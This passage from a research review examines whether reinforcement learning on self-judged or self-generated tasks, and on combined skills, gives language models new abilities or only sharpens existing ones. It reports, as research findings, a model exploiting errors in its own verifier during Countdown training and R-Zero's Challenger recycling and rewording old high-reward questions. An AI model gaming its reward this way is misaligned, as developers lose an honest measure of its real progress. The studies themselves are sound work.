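| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| Own verdicts, easier puzzles then harder ones | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| True labels, one round | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Own verdicts on easier puzzles, true labels on harder ones | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| True labels on both | 53.3% | 28.2% |

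The closed loops roughly doubled accuracy on puzzles larger than any in training. In the fairest comparisons, which match the amount of training, the model's own verdicts produced 62% of the gain from true labels, both in one round (9.7 points against 15.6) and with two stages (13.8 against 22.3). True labels in the first stage didn't improve the final overall score if the second stage had them, so labels mattered most on the harder puzzles.

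That share varied between models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one round of self-judged training raised accuracy from 17.3% to 19.4%, while true labels raised it to 30.6%. Training Gemma 3 4B on a mixture of open-ended reasoning problems also helped little, raising its MATH500 score from 75.8% to 77.4%.

Qi and colleagues interpret the gains as sharpening because coverage, measured by pass@32, hardly changed. After three rounds, Gemma 3 4B's pass@1 on the puzzles had risen by 13 points, but its pass@32 had risen only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH500, pass@32 rose from 93.8% to 94.0%.

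The puzzle result is weaker evidence than it looks. A puzzle with n people has only 2ⁿ possible answers, so 32 random guesses would solve a two-person puzzle almost every time and an eight-person puzzle 12% of the time. Guessing alone would reach an average pass@32 of about 60% across the seven puzzle sizes, which leaves limited room to detect new ability. A better test would report pass@32 for the largest puzzles alone, and for the models trained on true labels.

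### The exception at 12 billion parameters

Training a larger model on its own verdicts came much closer to matching training on true labels. The table compares one round of each across three sizes of Gemma 3, using the best threshold for the model's verdicts.

| Model size | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
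| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The 12B model with revision finished 0.8 points behind the version with true labels, a difference within the variation between runs. Revision helps when the model corrects more solutions than it spoils. In a test of 100 solutions, one revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 correct ones. The 1B model spoiled about as many as it corrected.

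This exception shows that a closed loop doesn't have to fall far short of one with labels, but labels may still add something. The true-label run used only the model's first attempts, while the closed-loop run also used revised solutions, and no run combined revision with true labels. The 12B model also got only one round of true labels, whereas a second stage on harder puzzles had raised the 4B model from 46.6% to 53.3%.

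Nor does it contradict the information limit on closed loops, because the statements in a puzzle already determine the answer.

### When the model also writes the problems

In Absolute Zero, a self-play system from 2025, the model proposes reasoning tasks based on code and tries to solve them. A code executor, a program that runs other programs, confirms that each task is valid and checks the answer. The loop needs no human-written problems or labels, but its rewards come from outside the model.

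R-Zero relies on votes instead. It starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, set out how the copies take turns training. For each question, the Solver gives several answers, and s is the share that agree with the most common one. The Challenger's reward is

min(s, 1 − s) − a penalty for repetition

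which is highest when half the answers agree. If nine out of ten agree, the first term is only 0.1. The Solver then trains on new questions from the Challenger, with the most common answer as the label.

The rule targets questions at the edge of the Solver's ability, where a vote is less reliable. An ambiguous question can split the answers just as a hard one does. In AlphaZero's self-play, by contrast, the rules of the game determine the winner however evenly matched the players are.

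In Li and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero raised the model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.1% after three iterations, but the score fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The decline was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to repetitive questions. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch, but it keeps no record of earlier batches, so the Challenger can return to old questions that earned high rewards. The Challenger can also reword a question without changing the mathematics. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits needs the same method as one about vehicles and their wheels. GPT-4o compared new questions with similar earlier ones and classified 71% of them as repeats at first and 84% later, even though R-Zero's repetition penalty was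 falling.

R-Diverse addresses this by storing past questions and penalising the Challenger for writing similar ones. Another model translates each question into a short program, and the system measures how similar the programs are, so that it compares methods instead of wording. Old questions make up 30% of the Solver's training data to limit forgetting.

With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five iterations and reached 52.6%. It reached 49.6% without the memory component and 50.5% without the comparison of methods. The share of new questions that repeated old ones fell only from 59% to 53%. According to labels from GPT-4o, the final Solver answered 50.5% of the fifth round's questions correctly, compared with 39.0% for the base model. That indicates progress on the generated questions, but without results at large k, we can't tell whether the model gained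 new ability or sharpened what it already had.

Repetition may not be the only cause of R-Zero's decline. The Solver still trains on majority votes, which He and colleagues found to cause collapse even on a fixed set of human-written problems. Replacing the votes with true answers while leaving the Challenger unchanged would show how much each cause contributes.

### Closed to labels or closed to facts

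Papers often describe all these systems as learning without supervision, although they differ in what enters from outside.

| Loop | Source of problems | Source of the check | What enters during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | People or existing datasets | Answer key or tests | Problems and verdicts |
| Majority voting on a fixed set | People or existing datasets | The model's votes | Problems |
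| Absolute Zero | The model | Code executor | Results of running programs |
| R-Zero | The model | The model's votes | Nothing |

Absolute Zero uses no human labels, but it does use facts from outside the model, since a program's output doesn't depend on what the model predicted. He and colleagues describe other loops of this kind, including some that reward the model for predicting what comes next in ordinary text. R-Zero uses neither human labels nor outside facts. R-Diverse generates the Solver's labels within the loop but uses outside models to measure similarity.

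An outside check alone does not make a loop useful for every task. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Absolute Zero averaged 46.4% on the mathematics benchmarks with the 4-billion-parameter model, below R-Zero's best result. Absolute Zero's executor provides reliable checks on coding tasks, whereas R-Zero trained directly on mathematics.

A loop can also do well without outside facts if the problem contains everything needed to check an answer. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, the arithmetic game that Gandhi and colleagues used, and based the rewards on each model's own verdicts. Finding a combination that reaches the target can take a long search, but checking one requires only a few sums. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from just above 60% accuracy to over 80%. Its base version improved with only one of two verification prompts. In the successful run, the verdicts became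 less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit their errors, but then recovered, and true accuracy kept rising.

He et al. class this as an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving. But the model still does the checking, so it can make mistakes that a calculator wouldn't. The method works because the numbers and the target are in the prompt. If the question were the melting point of a newly made compound, the model could neither calculate the answer from the prompt nor find it in its weights, and a vote among its answers would only select its most common guess.

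## Can training combine old skills into new ones?

Making each step more reliable can let a model complete a long solution, as the 50-step example showed, but only if the model also combines the steps. Public benchmarks are poorly suited to testing whether it can, because outsiders rarely know which combinations a model saw in pre-training. Researchers therefore invent tasks. If the functions or rules exist nowhere else, researchers can teach each skill separately, withhold the combinations, and know that a later success didn't come from memory.

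These experiments have produced conflicting results on tasks that look similar, mostly because the models started with different abilities and the training rewarded different things.

### Learning functions separately, then together

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or sorting the letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of one function at a time and had it work out the output. They then fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions, with the code deleted from the prompts. Because these prompts identified each function only by name, the model had to store the function's behaviour in its weights.

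In the second stage, the prompts contained only the functions' names. The team split the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and tested it on combinations from the other. The model had already learned every function in the test but had not been trained on combinations of them. The table compares three ways of running the second stage, all starting from the same model.

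| Second-stage training | Accuracy, two functions | Accuracy, three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on two-function problems | 15% | 2.6% at best |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%. Training on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90% but barely helped with longer problems.

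Accuracy still fell faster with each added function than it would if the steps were independent. In that case, a score of 64% on two functions would mean 80% per step, which would give 51% on three functions and 41% on four. One likely reason is that some functions lengthen the string, which makes the next step harder.

The weak result for rejection-sampling fine-tuning is surprising because the method is closely related to RLVR. But the fine-tuning run also used a learning rate 20 times as high, in addition to the usual differences between the two methods. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* compares the same methods on another task and finds that they differed mainly in the strategies they produced, rather than in how much they explored. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning produced many shortcuts, often invalid ones, while reinforcement learning concentrated on valid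 procedures that the model could reuse.

### What the model learned from combinations

Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the responses to three-function problems. Before the second stage, and after the two less successful kinds of training, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its failures, for example by analysing only one function. In over 35%, it misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, it never ignored the combination, and its most common failure was a mistake within a single function.

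This is good evidence that the model learned to handle combinations, but it may have been able to before the experiment. An ordinary Llama model was probably trained on a lot of code with nested functions. The first stage then fine-tuned it on about 116,000 examples with one function each, which could have taught it to stop after one. Reinforcement learning may have partly undone this. Testing the model on combinations with the code visible, before and after the first stage, would show how much.

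What the model learned also carried over to Countdown, the arithmetic game. The team taught a model the basic skills of both tasks in the first stage, then ran reinforcement learning on string problems only. Accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers rose from 17% to 35% when the string problems included combinations, but only to about 20% when they didn't. A model that had practised string combinations without learning the basics of Countdown failed completely.

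The pass@k curves also differ from those on standard benchmarks, where the base model usually catches up. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. The base model might still catch up with more attempts. For example, if training raised a success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the lead would be 63 points at 1,024 attempts but would shrink after many more. Still, the longer solutions were new at 1,024 attempts under the definition based on effective support.

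On two-function problems, the base model already succeeded fairly often when given many attempts, so reinforcement learning could reward correct solutions from the start. Training therefore sharpened existing behaviour on these short combinations, which led to new behaviour on longer ones.

### Unfamiliar patterns in Countdown

A longer chain of functions tests whether a model can repeat a familiar procedure more times. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates this from the ability to arrange familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. It replaces the numbers in each Countdown solution with letters, so that 9/3 + 1 becomes the pattern A/B + C.

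Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. The models then solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. In a separate experiment, they removed the pattern A/B + C from the training set, along with four-number extensions such as A/(B + C) + D. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns, starting with the three-number one.

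The base model could already write expressions with the missing patterns, but it very rarely used them on puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. The model therefore only needed to learn when to use them.

Countdown puzzles can have more than one solution, which makes it hard to withhold a pattern completely. With the numbers 6, 2 and 3 and a target of 4, both 6 × 2/3 and 6/3 + 2 are correct. A model could earn a reward for using the second pattern on a puzzle written for the first, so a strict test has to exclude such puzzles.

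The arrangement of the steps also affected how hard a pattern was to learn. To make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3, a player can write 8/(3 − 8/3). This expression starts with "8 divided by", and the complicated part that justifies the division comes last. For four-number patterns with division as the main operation, the smallest model's expressions were correct 88% of the time when the two sides had equal numbers of terms, 77% when the complicated part came first and 61% when it came last. Park and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble choosing an operation before it has written the part that justifies it. All these patterns use the same four arithmetic operations, so a model that can carry out each operation can't necessarily combine them in every order.

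### A long plateau and a sudden jump

In these experiments the base model could sometimes solve the simpler training problems. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for problems it couldn't solve at all. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game, into a small programming language. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and a program must decide whether to accept or reject the robot by removing colours from the front of the tape and adding colours to the end. In one family of problems, the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

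Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in this family, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RLVR made no progress, because every advantage is zero when every attempt fails. The team then tried three ways of rewarding the model.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail on the whole program | No progress |
| Share of individual tests passed | Early progress, then a plateau with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
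| Share of tests passed, then pass or fail | About 450 steps with under 1% fully correct, then a rapid rise to nearly 100% |

The share of tests passed is a *dense reward*, which scores some failed attempts higher than others. It probably isn't enough to teach a model to write complete solutions reliably, because a poor program can still earn partial credit. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes every test where accepting is correct. But the warm-up made complete solutions just common enough for the stricter reward to work.

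The researchers call the sudden rise *grokking*, a term for a network generalising abruptly after a long period of apparent failure. A model can still be learning during a plateau. Each training step used 768 attempts, so 450 steps used about 346,000. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, about 35 of those would be correct programs, and each success makes the next more likely. The test of the base model used only 12,800 attempts. The trained model solved every test problem, which is strong evidence of new behaviour at any realistic sampling budget.

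The dense reward supplied more outside information than a pass-or-fail verdict, but it didn't always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a complete solution. Practice on easier families could replace the warm-up, but only if they were closely related to the target. Pattern-matching problems prepared the model for the target family, while problems of similar difficulty that involved reading colours as binary numbers didn't.

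Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training problems covered six separate skills, including rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. After a plateau of about 200 steps, performance jumped again. The trained model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two skills, up from almost none, although it had never trained on those combinations.

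The model did much worse on problems that called for a different approach, where its success rate stayed near zero. In these problems, the starting conditions make a ball repeat exactly the same path, and a solution has to recognise and use that regularity.

### Skills that didn't combine

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project with the same lead researcher, found much less transfer in mathematics. The researchers wrote programs that generate problems from 40 templates, each built around one method. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of skills, with each skill in separate problems, then tested it on problems that required both.

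Training often greatly improved the separate skills. Accuracy on one type of geometry problem, for example, started at 13% and rose by nearly 70 points. But on problems that combined skills, most gains were around six points or less. Accuracy didn't improve at all on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials.

An example from the benchmark shows why such problems can be hard even for a model that has both skills. The task is to find the greatest common divisor of

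x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4

The training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, or for the real roots of one polynomial. The greatest common divisor of these two polynomials is x² + 1, which has no real roots. The first polynomial has a real root at 1, and the second has real roots at 2 and −2, so a model that only compares real roots will miss the common divisor. It has to adapt a method from the training problems instead. A string function, by contrast, works the same way inside a combination as it does alone.

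Results were better when the two skills were closely related. Two pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a neighbouring one reduced the gains.

Sun and colleagues also tested problems that resemble the training set but need a new strategy. The model might train on polynomials that it can factor by trying out fractions, then face

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

Trying fractions doesn't work here. The substitution x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic in t⁵. After training, accuracy on most problems of this type was still close to zero. Accuracy rose by ten points on one group of problems, but only because the old method worked on some of the easier ones. On another group, about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% to 40%, so training made the model less likely or less able to use an approach it already had.

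These results are good evidence that practising mathematical skills separately doesn't reliably teach a model to combine them. They are weaker evidence on whether reinforcement learning could teach combinations directly, because the training never rewarded any. Yuan and colleagues make this point about *OMEGA*, and their own model also failed when it practised only single functions. But the bouncing-ball experiment shows that a model doesn't always need to practise combining skills. Its researchers suggest that a program can combine two skills by joining pieces of code, whereas the mathematics problems require a new plan.

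### A model that had never seen a combination

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) did reward combinations in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* and still found no improvement. They trained small transformers of about 45 million parameters from scratch, which let them control everything the models had seen. The models learned two operations on five-character strings. *Traversal* replaces each character according to a fixed table, and *shift* moves the first character to the end.

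In the strictest condition, every pre-training example applied traversal twice or shift twice. The model scored 0% on problems that applied one of each, and GRPO didn't raise the score, even when the model trained on those mixed problems during GRPO. When mixed problems made up 2.5% of pre-training, the model scored 75% on them before any reinforcement learning. GRPO then added at most 6 points for one order of the operations and at most 10 for the other.

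Most of the ability to combine the operations therefore came from examples. Mixed problems made up 2.5% of the 67 million pre-training examples, or about 1.7 million problems.

The team also proves that the ideal GRPO solution can't raise a success rate of zero. This follows from the reweighting formula for a correctness reward. But the formula treats each prompt separately, and a real model's success rate is almost never exactly zero.

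Ni and colleagues also pre-trained a model on problems with two and three traversals and tested it on problems with only one, which it had never seen. It scored 0%, but GRPO on these problems raised the score by about six points. They explain that a single traversal is already part of the longer solutions. This is true, but two-step combinations of traversal and shift also consist of familiar parts, and the model tested on those started at zero and didn't improve. You therefore can't tell from a score of zero how close a model is to succeeding.

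### Complete solutions and single skills

Qu's framework, which considers complete solutions and primitive skills separately, helps explain why similar experiments give opposite results. It defines three regimes based on the model's state before reinforcement learning begins.

| Regime | Complete solutions | Primitive skills | What to expect from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Common enough to sample | Reliable | A large gain with one attempt and a smaller gain with many |
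| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | Gains at both if some attempts succeed, and otherwise none |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | Missing or unreliable | Little or no gain until other training supplies the skills |

In the fourth possible case, a model solves the whole problem but fails tests of its parts. Qu treats this as a sign that the measurement is flawed.

Qu tested the framework on three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 52814 into 28145, and G then turns that into 58145. Each test problem applied two to four operations, including both F and G.

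Each model first learned either F alone or both operations from examples. Some versions then trained on 100 or 300 examples of combinations. All versions went through the same 150 steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward only when every intermediate string was correct. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
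|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

When trained on both operations but no combinations of them, all three models could do F and G separately with almost no errors, but none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning helped only Gemma.

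Before reinforcement learning, Gemma solved only 6 of 2,000 training problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Those few successes were apparently enough to start the loop, and the model went on to solve nearly half the test problems. Someone who saw only its initial score of zero on new problems would have expected training to fail.

With a hundred examples of combinations, reinforcement learning became useful for both Qwen models and raised the share of problems they could solve within 64 attempts. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 300 examples, that share rose from 53% to 97%, whereas on many public benchmarks it stays flat or falls.

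The models that learned F alone are harder to fit into the framework. After 300 combinations, they still failed almost every test of G by itself but used G correctly in some complete solutions, so they had apparently learned it only as part of a combination. Reinforcement learning made those solutions much more common. In these experiments, whether a model ever sampled a complete solution predicted the outcome better than its scores on the separate skills did. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the separate skills improves the prediction.

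### Why similar experiments disagree

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model solved some of the two-function problems during training, so reinforcement learning could reward those attempts. The model that Ni and colleagues trained only on single operations probably produced no correct attempts, or too few to matter. In *OMEGA*, combined problems never appeared in training, so the loop could not reward a combination.

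The same explanation may apply to the results of *Select and Improve* (2026), in which a model had to solve a chain of algebra problems, passing each result to the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, it didn't help, even though the model could solve the separate problems. *Select and Improve* notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. But they began training with two steps, while *Select and Improve* began with three to five, where a model is less likely to succeed by chance. Starting reinforcement learning with two-problem chains, without worked examples, would test whether length explains the difference.

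Some models need practice on single steps instead. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, models trained only on single operations became able to solve many longer problems. Those models could probably already follow a list of operations but made too many mistakes carrying them out. Getting better at single steps won't help a model that ignores every function after the first.

According to Qu, a December 2025 paper by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion in a controlled setting. The gains from reinforcement learning depended strongly on whether the target tasks were near the limit of what the model could already do. Using part of a fixed computing budget for *mid-training*, a stage between general pre-training and reinforcement learning, could make the later gains generalise substantially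 better. Qu concludes that developers should judge mid-training by how well it prepares a model for reinforcement learning, not only by the model's scores right after mid-training.

The edge of the model's ability also moves as it improves, so a single test of the original base model can't show what the model could do after a series of training stages.

### Does a new combination count as new behaviour?

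Combining familiar steps can still count as new behaviour, since almost any solution consists of familiar steps if we divide it finely enough. A mathematician can know every technique a proof needs and still fail to find the proof. A defender of the sharpening view can point out that the model already knew the functions and had probably seen nested code, but that knowledge didn't guarantee that it could combine them.

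The Manufactoria solutions are clearly new by the standard of effective support, and so are many solutions to the longer string problems. The solutions in Qu's amplification cases aren't new, because the base model already solved those problems.

Learning how to combine functions makes many solutions available at once, whereas memorising f(g(x)) adds only a single procedure. Yuan and colleagues' model could combine functions it had never practised together, and the benefit carried over to arithmetic.

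None of these experiments shows a loop producing a new primitive skill or a new strategy. Models still solved almost none of the *OMEGA* problems that needed an unfamiliar method, and almost none of the repeating paths in the bouncing-ball task. But the training didn't reward success on either, so these results test whether new strategies appear as a side effect. A stronger test would reward the new strategy directly, using a dense reward if complete solutions were too rare to learn from.

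### From invented tasks to large models

Invented tasks make the skills easy to identify, but they leave out much of what makes real problems difficult. A string problem states which functions to apply and in what order, whereas someone writing a proof has to choose the lemmas and decide how they fit together. Qu describes a 2025 study, *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, in which reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions to problems they could already approach. Weak planning still limited them on less familiar problems.

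Some evidence comes from larger models and ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. It trained models on pairs of problems, tested them on chains of three, and compared them with models trained by reinforcement learning on the original separate problems.

| Model size | Trained on separate problems | Trained on pairs |
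|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Practice on short combinations therefore helped with longer ones at every model size, as it had with string functions. But the models trained on separate problems already solved 40% to 70% of the chains. The gains show that training made the models more reliable, but don't establish that the larger models could do something they couldn't do before.

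Large models also differ from the small transformers that Ni and colleagues trained because the text used to pre-train large models contains many examples of combined skills. Large models are therefore more likely to start with some ability to combine common operations, though they may lack useful examples of a rare combination in advanced mathematics or an unfamiliar programming language.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends prioritising multi-step tasks with checkable results, because training on combinations of skills also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills might not be enough for combinations. For an assistant that uses software tools, that would mean rewarding complete workflows, in which the result of one call determines the next, as well as correct individual calls. According to Qu's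 results, a model that never completes a workflow will first need worked examples, shorter tasks or partial rewards.
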